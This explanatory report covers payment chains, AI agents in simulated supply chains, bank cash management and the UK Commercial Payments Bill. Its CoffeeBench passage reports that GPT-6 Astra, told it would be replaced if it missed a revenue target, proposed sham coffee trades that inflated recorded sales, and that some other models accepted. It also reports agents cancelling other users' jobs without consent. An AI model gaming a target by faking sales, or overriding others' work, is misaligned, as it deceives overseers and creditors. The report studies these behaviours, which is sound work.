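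American law already gives sellers a step between waiting for payment and stopping deliveries. As Herrick explains, a seller worried about a customer's credit can demand reasonable assurance of payment, and may stop goods in transit if it gets none. A credit-control agent could make that demand on day 1 and keep delivering while the buyer's agent answers. The answer would have to be something the seller can check, such as A's signed order or a lender's commitment, because an unsupported explanation could be false, like those Panaxia's clients received for late payment.

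## What do experiments with interacting agents show?

Researchers have put AI agents in charge of a supply chain's orders, a bank's cash and the accounts of small simulated firms. The agents often do better than people on average. But results can differ widely between identical runs, and a group of agents can do badly even when each one acts sensibly. Most experiments test only one of the channels described above, such as over-ordering or holding back cash.

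### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a management exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain. The players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a firm owes but can't deliver costs $1.

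In the standard beer game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. If each firm tries to keep three weeks' sales on order, the retailer has 12 cases on order when sales double and wants 24. It orders 20 cases, 8 to replace the week's sales and 12 to fill the gap. If the wholesaler mistakes 20 for the new weekly demand, it wants 60 cases on order instead of 12, and orders 68. This growth in orders from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect. When the beer arrives a few weeks later, the firms no longer need it, and orders collapse.

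*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in all four roles of a supply-chain game and compared their results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. In a 20-week game, eleven student teams had an average cost of $3,207, excluding a twelfth team whose cost was above $200,000. The best agents averaged $652, or 80% less. These agents used a small Qwen model, saw customers' current demand and had a cap on their spending.

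Four teams with very high costs pulled up the students' average. Compared with the median team's cost of $1,735, the agents saved 62%, and their average cost was lower than even the best student team's $696. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Without extra help, agents using the older GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093, more than twice the students' average.

### Identical games, different results

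Long and colleagues also ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, without extra help:

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Student teams' costs in the 20-week game varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 90% of the average. But those teams were made up of different people, and a firm can keep a manager who has done well. The agents were the same software in the same situation, so a firm cannot pick the good runs in advance.

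Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for run-to-run differences that grow as orders pass up the chain, or as the weeks go by. For a given week t, they measure the growth from one firm to the next as

Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

Here qₖ,ₜ is firm k's order in week t, firm k−1 is its customer, and Varᵣ is the variance across the repeated runs. If the standard deviation of week 15 orders across the runs is 2 cases for the retailer and 4 for the wholesaler, the ratio is 4²/2² = 4. A ratio above 1 means that differences between runs grow up the supply chain. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares variances over the weeks of a single game, so it can't show whether the agents would order the same amounts if the game were repeated.

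In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences between runs also grew over time, because an unusual order in an early week changes stocks and backlogs in later ones. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases every week, orders still varied in much the same way, so the agents themselves were causing part of the instability.

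A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows how this could happen. If one firm's orders contain some random variation, the least variance that this can cause grows by a constant factor at each firm further up:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

θ is the number of weeks of expected sales that a firm aims to have in stock or on order, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order it received. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6, so the variance grows nearly 18-fold between the retailer and the factory. In a real chain, the factory's invoices would swing along with the orders.

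### Votes, spending caps and training

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and the results stayed about as unstable as before. Voting can remove random slips but not mistakes the model makes most of the time, such as overreacting to a shortage or ignoring beer already on its way.

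A hard spending cap worked much better. Each agent could spend no more than twice the total customer demand over the whole game. In the 20-week game, this cut average costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen, which had done well without the cap. In the 25-week game, the cap lowered Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%, and reduced the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 12%.

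The cap works by blocking the huge orders that agents place after running out of stock. However, Long and colleagues knew in advance how much customers would buy. A firm that has to guess could set the cap too high to help, or so low that it blocks orders the firm needs.

Further training helped most. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. One shared model learned from all four positions in the chain. In the standard 25-week game, its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and its highest cost from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the average cost.

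Training a separate model for each firm, on that firm's costs alone, gave worse results than no training at all. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn from costs across the whole chain. But the most successful shared model was also trained by scoring each order on the later costs of the firm that placed it, so learning from all four positions may have mattered more than sharing a goal. Separate companies would rarely train a model together, but a software vendor with customers on both sides of many contracts could train a shared one.

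Agents' costs also depended on the information they had and how their instructions were worded. Telling every firm the customers' current demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Asking agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of "total costs" cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The same change raised Qwen's costs by 70% in the paper's figures, although the paper describes the effect on advanced models as negligible. A firm that rewords its ordering agent's instructions could therefore unintentionally change its suppliers' workload.

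### Agents compared with people

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a similar game with random customer demand of between 0 and 8 cases. Every player knew the range. The game lasted 20 rounds, and each set-up ran 32 times. Orders still swung more the further up the chain they went, as they do with people. The table compares the variance of orders with that in two earlier experiments on people:

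| Players | Mean variance | Median variance | Median variance when players see one another's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 | 12 |
| People, first experiment | 8,434 | 20 | 18 |
| People, second experiment | 1,148 | 31 | 20 |

On average, people's orders were hundreds of times more erratic than the agents', but the medians were close, because a few people placed extremely large orders and the agents did not. The models built for longer reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, ordered more steadily than the other two. Sharing stock levels also made orders steadier in all four groups of agents.

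Jiang and colleagues also tried a fixed formula that adjusts orders to recent demand, and found no significant bullwhip effect. A simple rule may therefore be safer than a language model for routine restocking. The reason to use an agent would be to handle situations that the rule's designer did not foresee.

### Newer models

Some newer experiments include much stronger models than these tests did. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 a simulated supply chain with hidden problems. Each model ran the chain alone 50 times. The models identified the problem in 84% to 88% of cases, typically within about a week of its start.

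Two of the four models still did worse overall than a simple rule that ignored the warning signs. Sometimes they ordered too little, too late, and sometimes they paid too much for protection. The two models with the lowest scores were the quickest to name the problem. In credit control, an agent could likewise be right that a customer is in trouble and still choose a response that costs its firm more than waiting would.

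STOCKTAKE has only one agent in each run, so it can't show whether newer models have a smaller agent bullwhip. The 25-step Beer Game in *EnterpriseBench* (2026), also scored by total cost, would be one way to find out.

### A language model as a bank's cash manager

The Bank for International Settlements' experiment, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a cash manager at a bank. The bank has to pay other banks during the day, but holding cash for this purpose is costly. The model faced three situations, ten times each:

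| Situation | Usual choice | Times chosen, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period | Delay both small payments | 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1 and hold back $2 | 9 |
| Cash to set aside before the day starts, with $5 to pay first, probably an urgent $10 later, and a 99% chance of receiving $5 each time | Set aside $5 | 8 |

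These are sensible choices for a cautious bank, though the second is a poor compromise. It leaves too little for the urgent payment if no money comes in, and doesn't make full use of the $2 that will probably arrive.

The model was extremely cautious in the first situation. It delayed the two small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven out of ten when it was 0.1%. Delaying $2 for certain to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying $10 is worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar is at least 40 times as bad as delaying an ordinary one. The prompt didn't specify how much worse it was, so the model's answer depended on what it assumed "urgent" meant. A payables agent that behaved the same way would delay paying small suppliers in case a large urgent bill arrived, even when that was very unlikely.

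The model was better at recognising when to involve a person. In a separate test, it was given several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million, and it tended to ask for human review.

The experiment did not include several such agents paying one another. That test was left to future work, but the first and third situations suggest why it matters. In the third, the model set aside only $5 because it expected other banks to pay it. In the first, other banks were waiting for it. If every bank used the same model, each could hold back payments while counting on the others to pay, and the 99% in the prompt would be far too optimistic. This is an inference from two separate tests.

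### Six firms run by agents

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which agents on both sides of each contract negotiate the price, the quantity and a payment term of up to 90 days. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, and each firm starts with $7,000. Late invoices cost the buyer 0.1% a day. Once an invoice is more than 30 days overdue, the simulation takes the money from the buyer's account. A buyer that can't pay goes bankrupt, and its suppliers write off what it owed them.

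Eight models took turns running one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had the highest average net income as the roaster, $15,925, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. A simple fixed program earned $3,163, more than three of the eight models.

Hard bargaining explains part of the winner's profit. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 a kilogram, and the others paid $5 to $7. The two farms together earned $3,100 in its runs and between $5,000 and $13,000 in the other models' runs. A buyer's agent that bargains this well leaves its suppliers with less cash to survive a late payment. The effect would probably be weaker in most real markets, because these farms had only two roasters to sell to.

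Some agents also changed the timing of their payments. On day 14 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 forecast that its cash would fall to about $550 and wrote itself a note to "pay invoices ON due date (not early)." GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that paid each invoice when it fell due and skipped any offer from a buyer who wanted more than 30 days to pay. These are single examples, but in them agents held on to cash and limited credit without being told to.

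Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed a sham exchange in which the two would sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, on 90-day terms, and each would record $30,000 in sales. When GPT-6 Astra also ran the rival roaster, such trades went through in all three runs. With other models as the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted in all three runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in two and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

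Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on such trades, stopped the trades in all three runs with two GPT-6 Astra agents. Three runs per setting can show that something happens but are too few to estimate how often.

In a payment chain, sham trades would do harm in two ways. A credit-control agent that read the accounts would see strong sales and might offer more credit. Each roaster would also owe the other $30,000, more than four times its starting cash. The simulation ended after 30 days, so neither had to pay.

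### Many agents and one shared limit

When several firms draw on the same cash, goods or delivery slots, their agents need to coordinate as well as bargain. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. The teams did worse in all four, even when the agents could message one another.

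In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that couldn't. Agents were less active in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent.

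The group orders are closer to a payment problem. One user made a specific request, such as paying a larger share of the cost. A single agent granted such requests about twice as often as a team did. In the teams, the request reached the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of cases, but that agent read it before acting in only 47% to 67%. A credit-control agent could similarly stop deliveries before reading a message with a new payment date.

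A simple check fixed many of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the final order until the agent had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. However, the check can't ensure that messages are true, and a second AI model acting as judge found unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

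Separate agents can do better than a single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Claude Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But these users' interests conflicted only mildly, and they could all gain from a compromise. A buyer and a seller disputing an overdue invoice have a sharper conflict, and neither is likely to let one agent act for both.

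Agents that can't see one another's choices may also react the same way to the same warning. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

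Suppliers' agents could all react the same way to a rumour about a customer, much as Toys R Us's suppliers did. In the road experiment, though, people did better than agents. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people.

Giving agents different inputs can help them spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs on a shared resource. With two of the models, groups averaged 6.0 and 5.0 jobs without help, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. Giving all nine the same number didn't help reliably. A third model, Claude Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. Payables agents might similarly use different numbers to pick different payment days, but these experiments didn't test that.

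### Orders, credit and default together

None of these experiments measures how a default spreads between firms run by agents:

| Experiment | Orders | Trade credit | Default | Agents on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bank for International Settlements | No | No | No | No |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Group purchases only | No | No | No, users share a resource |
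| Sugiura and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Possible, but no results on its spread | Yes |

CoffeeBench comes closest to modeling a payment-chain failure, because an unpaid invoice in it can bankrupt a supplier. But its rules fix the grace period at 30 days after the due date. A seller's agent can refuse new sales but can't demand its money sooner, so the simulation leaves out the faster reactions that could start a cascade. Firms also can't borrow from a bank, which rules out the quick loans that could stop one.

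A direct test would delay one customer's payment in such a simulation and count the firms that fail. It would compare slow and fast credit control, with and without access to loans, and compare agents that share a model with agents that don't. Repeating the test with fixed rules or human players in place of the agents would show how much of the damage came from using agents.

The experiment would also need many runs. If a cascade happened in one run out of 50 on average, three runs would have a 6% chance of showing one, and 30 runs a 45% chance. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 150 runs of each version. A 90-day run of CoffeeBench costs $124 on average, and at that price each version would cost about $18,600.

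## Do prompt-payment laws make chains safer?

A prompt-payment law caps payment terms, requires interest on late payments or makes firms publish how fast they pay. The United Kingdom may soon have a law that does all three. Earlier reforms helped small French hauliers survive and small American contractors hire, but a Chilean retailer bought less from the suppliers it had to pay sooner. None of the studies of these reforms measured a cascade, so conclusions about how such laws affect payment chains are partly inference.

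### The Commercial Payments Bill

The British government introduced the Commercial Payments Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The bill would give private firms at most 60 days to pay and public authorities at most 30 on the contracts it covers, according to *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights* (Salvador, 2026). Late payers would owe interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate (government overview, *Commercial Payments Bill*, 2026). With a base rate of 4%, that would be 12% a year, or about £99 on a £10,000 invoice paid 30 days late.

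British suppliers have had a right to interest at this rate since a 1998 act, but contracts could replace it with another remedy. According to Westminster Brief's *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026), Lord Leong, the minister in charge of the bill, told the Lords that suppliers rarely enforce the right for fear of harming their relationship with customers. The bill would restrict contract terms that remove the interest.

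A buyer that disputes an invoice late, or without giving enough information, would owe the supplier a fixed sum. This rule could matter as much as the cap, because disputes accounted for 64% of the unpaid money in the French register.

The Small Business Commissioner, a public official who helps small firms get paid, would gain the power to investigate and fine larger companies that persistently pay late. The Commissioner could also rule on payment disputes between small and larger firms without a court, and the rulings would bind both sides in the interim. Large companies, which must already publish payment data twice a year, would also have to report the interest they have paid and still owe. The boards of persistent late payers would have to explain themselves publicly.

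The bill would also ban retentions, the part of a builder's fee that a customer holds back in case of defects. *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026), by the construction cost data company BCIS, cites government figures showing that customers release 65% of retentions late and builders never recover 20%. Starting two years after the ban takes effect, new contracts could not include retentions, and existing clauses would lapse a year later.

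The cap leaves out a lot of trade. The software company Employment Hero lists three exemptions: contracts between two large companies, contracts where the buyer is the smaller firm, and imports and exports. The government added exemptions after hearing from retailers who import goods and from booksellers who pay for books after selling them, according to the Small Business Commissioner's *A Bill progresses at pace through Parliament* (2026). Philip King, a former interim commissioner, points out in Ingham's *£11bn late payment crackdown risks 'car crash', ex-tsar warns* (2026) that the rules would not cover buyers with fewer than 250 staff. Firms of that size are the vast majority of British companies, and King says they often pay one another late.

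The bill is not yet law. Peers proposed a cap of 30 days, or a later move to 45, but withdrew these amendments or did not press them to a vote. The Lords finished their detailed examination on 21 July 2026 and their report stage on 15 September. According to Salvador, the third reading, the last debate in that house, was set for 20 October. If the timetable held, the bill is now before the House of Commons. Westminster normally seeks the Scottish Parliament's consent when a bill touches Scottish powers. A committee of that parliament was still sending letters about the bill on 25 November, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Commercial Payments Bill* (2026). The Small Business Commissioner hopes for final approval by the end of 2026 or early 2027, followed by three or four months of detailed regulations.

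### Europe and the United States

The European Union's 2011 late payment directive caps payment periods at 60 days, but private firms can agree on a longer period if it is not "grossly unfair" to the supplier. Public authorities have 30 days, or up to 60 in some cases, such as health care. Late payers owe interest at least 8 percentage points above the European Central Bank's rate, plus at least €40 for collection costs. Member states had until March 2013 to put the directive into national law. More than a decade later, Pozo and colleagues still found an average payment period of over 60 days.

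In September 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2011 directive with a regulation that would limit payment terms in commercial contracts to 30 days. The European Parliament voted in April 2024 for a softer version that allowed 60 days by agreement and up to 120 for seasonal or slow-selling goods. The member states' governments, which also have to approve it, were still divided a year later, and the directive stayed in force.

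American federal law sets payment deadlines for government agencies but not for most private contracts. Under the Prompt Payment Act of 1982, agencies have 30 days to pay most invoices and less for some, such as 14 days for construction progress payments. An agency that pays late must automatically add interest. In 2011 the government introduced QuickPay, a policy of paying small contractors within 15 days, and Congress later wrote the 15-day goal into law.

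| Law | Private buyers | Public buyers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Commercial Payments Bill | 60 days, with exemptions | 30 days | Before Parliament |
| EU directive of 2011 | 60 days, unless firms agree on more | 30 days, sometimes 60 | In force |
| EU regulation proposed in 2023 | 30 days | 30 days | Governments divided |
| US federal rules | No general cap | 30 days, with a goal of 15 for small firms | In force |

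### What happened when terms got shorter

In 2006, France first tried a strict cap in one industry, requiring customers of road hauliers to pay within 30 days of the invoice. Barrot (2016), in *Trade Credit and Industry Dynamics*, compared the change in hauliers' defaults with the change among firms the law did not cover. The cap cut hauliers' probability of default by 25% (for example, from 4% a year to 3%). The fall lasted, and it came mostly from hauliers that were short of cash. Hauliers' profits did not fall, and more small firms entered the business.

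This is the strongest evidence that shorter terms prevent failures, but haulage is an especially favourable case. A haulier's main costs are drivers and fuel, and it can't wait 90 days to pay its drivers. The cap therefore probably cut the time hauliers waited for payment much more than the time they took to pay others. A manufacturer that buys most of its materials on credit would gain less from the same rule.

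*The Employment Effects of Faster Payment* (Barrot and Nanda, 2020) uses the QuickPay reform to study a much larger group of firms. The reform covered contracts worth about $64 billion a year and paid small contractors about 15 days sooner. A contractor with $1 million a year in federal sales gets a one-time gain of about $41,000 in cash, which it keeps for as long as it keeps the contracts. The paper compares employment growth in places and industries with many of these contracts to growth in those with few.

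Employment grew faster where more payments sped up. In a 2016 version of the paper, payroll rose by about 10 cents for each accelerated dollar, and two-thirds of the increase came from new hires. But the contractors hired some people whom other local firms would otherwise have employed, an effect that a study of the contractors alone would have missed. The net effect on jobs was positive overall and close to zero where unemployment was low.

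QuickPay provides little evidence about whether private buyers can afford to pay sooner, because the buyer was the US government, which could easily find the money. A firm with thin reserves might have had to cut its orders to pay sooner.

A rule change in Chile required a large retailer to pay some of its small suppliers within 30 days, when it had usually taken about 90. *Financial Contracting and Organizational Form* (Breza and Liberman, 2017) compares the retailer's purchases of the same products from these suppliers and from others, so a change in shoppers' tastes can't explain the results. The rule made the retailer 11% less likely to buy from a supplier it had to pay sooner. The retailer also moved some purchasing to its own subsidiaries and bought less overall.

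Whether suppliers gain from the rule depends on their borrowing costs. Suppose a supplier keeps a fifth of each sale as profit and, on a rough reading of the result, loses 11% of its sales to the retailer. Its lost profit equals 2.2% of its former sales. In return, it is paid 60 days sooner on its remaining sales, which each year is worth about 0.9% of its former sales if it borrows at 6%, 2.2% at 15%, and 4.4% at 30%. The rule therefore helps suppliers that can hardly borrow and hurts those that can borrow at low rates.

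The French and Chilean rules also differed in how easily a buyer could avoid them. A French shipper had to pay every haulier within 30 days, so it could not avoid the rule by changing hauliers. The Chilean retailer could switch to a supplier of the same product that the rule did not cover. In this respect, the British bill is closer to the Chilean rule. A large British buyer that wants 90 days to pay could buy from another large company or from abroad, because the bill exempts both kinds of contract. This is an inference from the exemptions, and for many goods the buyer will have no convenient alternative. But the small suppliers that are easiest to replace would be most at risk of losing business, and many of them badly need the money early.

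### Do interest and publicity make buyers pay?

Interest can discourage late payment only if suppliers collect it. Suppliers rarely do so in Britain, and Boissay and Gropp found that only about 15% did in France. The American rule avoids this problem because a federal agency adds the interest itself, so the contractor doesn't have to complain to a customer.

Customers owe British businesses £26 billion in overdue payments at any given time, according to government research that Salvador reports. If every business collected 12% interest on this debt, the total would be about £3 billion a year. By the same research's estimate, late payment costs the economy almost £11 billion a year, though that is a much broader measure.

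If late payments carried 12% interest, a large company that can borrow at 6% would lose money by paying late, so it should stop. A company whose bank has refused it more credit may be glad to get money at 12%. Interest should therefore discourage buyers who have the cash and pay late out of habit, while leaving the option open to buyers in an emergency. That is close to ideal for a payment chain, because late payment by rich buyers drains suppliers' cash needlessly, but late payment by firms in trouble sometimes prevents a default.

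The evidence on publicity is encouraging but weak. The median time to pay in large British companies' reports fell from 35 days in 2018 to 32 in 2025, though manufacturers still took 45 days. The median share of invoices paid late fell from 25% to 15%. There is no comparison group, so other changes, such as better accounting software, may explain part of the improvement. The reporting thresholds also changed in 2025, which may have altered the mix of companies.

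A more serious problem, Ingham adds, is that at best about half the companies that should file these reports do so. Failing to file is a crime, but the authorities have never prosecuted anyone for it. If the companies that don't file are slower payers, the true figures are worse than the published ones. Fines could help but may not be enough. France has had a 60-day cap since 2009, with fines of up to €2 million, and Gonzalez still found that more than half of its large firms averaged more than 60 days. The Conservative Lord Hunt of Wirral argued in the Lords that the success of the British reforms would depend on resources. The government has promised the Commissioner more resources but, according to BCIS, did not commit to publishing a funding plan.

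### Less money at risk

A cap reduces how much a supplier can lose at once. Suppose a supplier with assets of £1 million sells £2,000 worth of goods a day to one customer. The customer's debt at any moment is £2,000 times the number of days it takes to pay. The last column uses the Swedish estimates of how much a failed customer raises a supplier's own risk of bankruptcy:

| Days to pay | Customer's debt | Share of the supplier's assets | Added risk if the customer fails |
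|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | £180,000 | 18% | 4.1 points |
| 60 | £120,000 | 12% | 2.8 points |
| 30 | £60,000 | 6% | 2.8 points |

The Swedish study grouped claims between 5% and 15% of assets together, so the last two rows show the same risk, though the risk with 30-day terms is probably lower. Customers also tend to fall behind before they fail. If this customer stops paying two months before its bankruptcy and the supplier keeps delivering, the debt grows by about £120,000 whatever the payment terms. Capping terms at 60 days instead of 90 would then reduce the loss only from £300,000 to £240,000. Noticing the missed payments quickly and stopping deliveries would save the supplier more than the cap does.

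Laws on payment terms also do little for old debts once a customer becomes insolvent. BCIS reports that peers raised this gap during the debate, using the utility Thames Water as their example. If an important company enters special administration, a form of insolvency that keeps its services running, the bill would protect payment for later deliveries, but earlier debts would still rank as ordinary unsecured debt. One unofficial estimate in the debate put the possible losses of Thames Water's suppliers at £835 million. The government agreed to look at the gap again.

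If each bankruptcy causes m further ones on average, and these cause others in turn, 100 initial bankruptcies become 100 / (1 − m) in total. The Swedish data suggest an m of about 0.08 in ordinary years, which gives a total of 109. If a cap made debts smaller and so reduced m by a third, the total would be 106. Cutting the initial failures by 25%, as happened among French hauliers, would instead reduce the total to about 82.

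In ordinary times, then, the main benefit is that fewer firms fail in the first place. In a severe crisis, the spread of failures from firm to firm matters more. If each failure caused 0.3 more on average (an invented value of m), 100 initial failures would become 143 in total, and making m a third smaller would reduce that to 125. This calculation is too simple for a crisis, because firms then run out of cash at the same time as well as one after another.

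### Who has to find the cash?

Shorter terms don't create money. If a supplier receives £60,000 sooner, its customer has to pay £60,000 sooner. The table shows what happens to three invented firms when all terms drop from 90 days to 60:

| Firm | Sells on credit each day | Buys on credit each day | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulier | £2,000 | £200 | +£54,000 |
| Furniture maker | £2,000 | £1,200 | +£24,000 |
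| Shop that sells for cash | £0 | £1,400 | −£42,000 |

The haulier gains a large buffer. The shop has to borrow, use its savings or buy less, as the Chilean retailer did. Under the British exemptions, the furniture maker would gain more than the table shows if its supplier is larger. It could still pay that supplier after 90 days while collecting from big customers after 60, and so gain the full £60,000.

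The exemptions therefore move the cost of finance toward large buyers. Boissay and Gropp found that large firms usually absorb a shortfall rather than pass it on, so they are probably the right firms to bear this cost. But some large buyers are weak. Saks Global relied on unpaid suppliers to stay open in the year before its bankruptcy. A strictly enforced 60-day cap would have limited those suppliers' losses, but it might also have made Saks go bankrupt sooner.

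Moving to shorter terms also temporarily strains buyers' cash. If a firm switches all new invoices from 90 days to 60 on 1 March, its February and March invoices fall due at about the same time. For 30 days, the firm has to pay two days' worth of bills every day. If thousands of buyers switched on the same date, the weakest would all be short of cash in the same month.

A gradual change avoids this. If terms shorten by one day every ten days, going from 90 days to 60 takes 300 days, and the buyer's daily payments are only about 11% higher than usual during that time. The government has promised a transition period and says the new rules will not apply retrospectively. But payments would still bunch if most firms waited until the last permitted date to change their contracts.

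### How strictly to enforce

Suppliers that wait for late payment give the chain a buffer, and strict enforcement could remove part of it. The British bill leaves suppliers most of the choice about whether to wait. None of the measures in the government's overview requires a supplier to stop deliveries, and interest alone is unlikely to make a rescue fail. In the chain where B owes C 70 and needs 30 more days, interest at 12% adds 0.7 to the debt, which is what the bank loan costs in that example. Both firms are far better off if B pays the interest than if it defaults.

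Penalties on buyers are more likely to do harm. A company that is short of cash and fears a fine will pay the suppliers that the law protects and make the others wait. A large supplier can usually manage the delay, but a medium-sized one may not. Its own suppliers may also struggle, because a buyer with fewer than 250 staff can pay them late without breaking the new rules. The cap could therefore push some late payment onto companies that the bill doesn't cover. No study appears to have tested this.

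### What agents would change

Agents could take over much of the work of complying with these laws and claiming under them. There is no direct evidence yet, so this is an inference from the rules and from what agents have done elsewhere.

A £1,000 invoice paid a month late earns about £10 in interest, too little to justify half an hour's work. A credit-control agent could claim it on every invoice for almost nothing. It could also notice when a dispute arrives too late, claim the fixed sum, and prepare a case for the Commissioner. A buyer's agent could work out which suppliers the law protects, track due dates and assemble the half-yearly report. If many companies fail to file because it is a chore, automating the report might make the published figures much more complete.

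Software that makes it easier to claim interest doesn't remove a supplier's fear of losing the customer. If every supplier's software charged interest by default, no single supplier would stand out. But a buyer's sourcing agent that ranks suppliers by total cost would count interest as a cost, and could gradually shift orders to suppliers that don't claim it, without any manager deciding to punish anyone. In June, Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment that would bar a larger business from ending a contract or worsening its terms because a small one had taken a dispute to the Commissioner (Parallel Parliament, *Commercial Payments Bill 2026-27*, 2026). If the facts pointed to retaliation, the larger business would have to show that it had another reason, which would be difficult if it couldn't explain its agent's ranking. The amendment probably wouldn't cover a supplier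 that claimed interest without going to the Commissioner.

The greater danger is that payables agents treat the legal maximum as the normal date. People worry about this even without agents. King asked what happens if companies that now pay in 30 days move to 60, and Financial Institutions News' *Commercial Payments Bill continues Lords progression* reports that peers raised the same concern. Suppose a supplier makes 30% of its sales to customers who take 90 days to pay and 70% to customers who take 30, an average of 48 days. The cap brings the slow customers down to 60 days and the average to 39. If all the fast customers then move to 60 days, the average rises to 60, and the supplier is worse off than before the law. It breaks even if about 43% of the fast customers move.

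An agent can renegotiate hundreds of small contracts in an afternoon to gain 30 more days to pay, which managers might not bother to do. Pactum already advertises longer payment terms as a benefit of its software. Agents could ask for longer terms without a legal cap, but a cap gives every buyer the same number to ask for and makes that number look reasonable.

Late-payment interest won't stop an agent from paying at the last moment. For a buyer that borrows at 6%, paying a £10,000 invoice five days early costs about £8, while paying it one day late costs about £3 in interest at 12%. An agent that compares only these sums will leave no safety margin before the deadline. It would leave one only if it also considered fines, the published share of invoices paid late, or the risk that suppliers stop deliveries.

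Without a margin before the legal deadline, a small fault can affect many suppliers at once. Suppose a buyer has 200 suppliers that each send one invoice a month. If the invoices arrive evenly over the month, a one-day failure of the payment software makes the buyer late with about ten suppliers. If they all arrive on the last day of the month, the same failure makes it late with all 200, and the suppliers' credit-control agents would all detect a missed legal deadline on the same morning. Using different AI models would not help much, because the suppliers would still share the same deadline. Even a few days' grace would let most of these payments arrive before any supplier stopped a delivery.

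Agents could also follow the rules and still delay payment. The British fixed sum applies to disputes that a buyer raises late or explains poorly. An agent could avoid it by promptly raising a well-documented query about almost every invoice, and doing so would cost the buyer practically nothing. The agent could instead settle real mistakes in minutes. The effect would depend on what the buyer asked it to do and on how quickly the Commissioner dealt with weak disputes.

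A buyer's agent could also pay on time in a way that leaves the supplier waiting. If agents paid through a platform that held the money for two weeks, the buyer's records would show payment on day 60 while the supplier still couldn't use the money to pay its own bills. A proposed amendment to the UK Parliament's *Commercial Payments Bill* would count an invoice as paid only when the supplier receives the money, and would give anyone who collects it on the supplier's behalf seven days to pass it on. The amendment is about online marketplaces, but agents' payments could be delayed in the same way.

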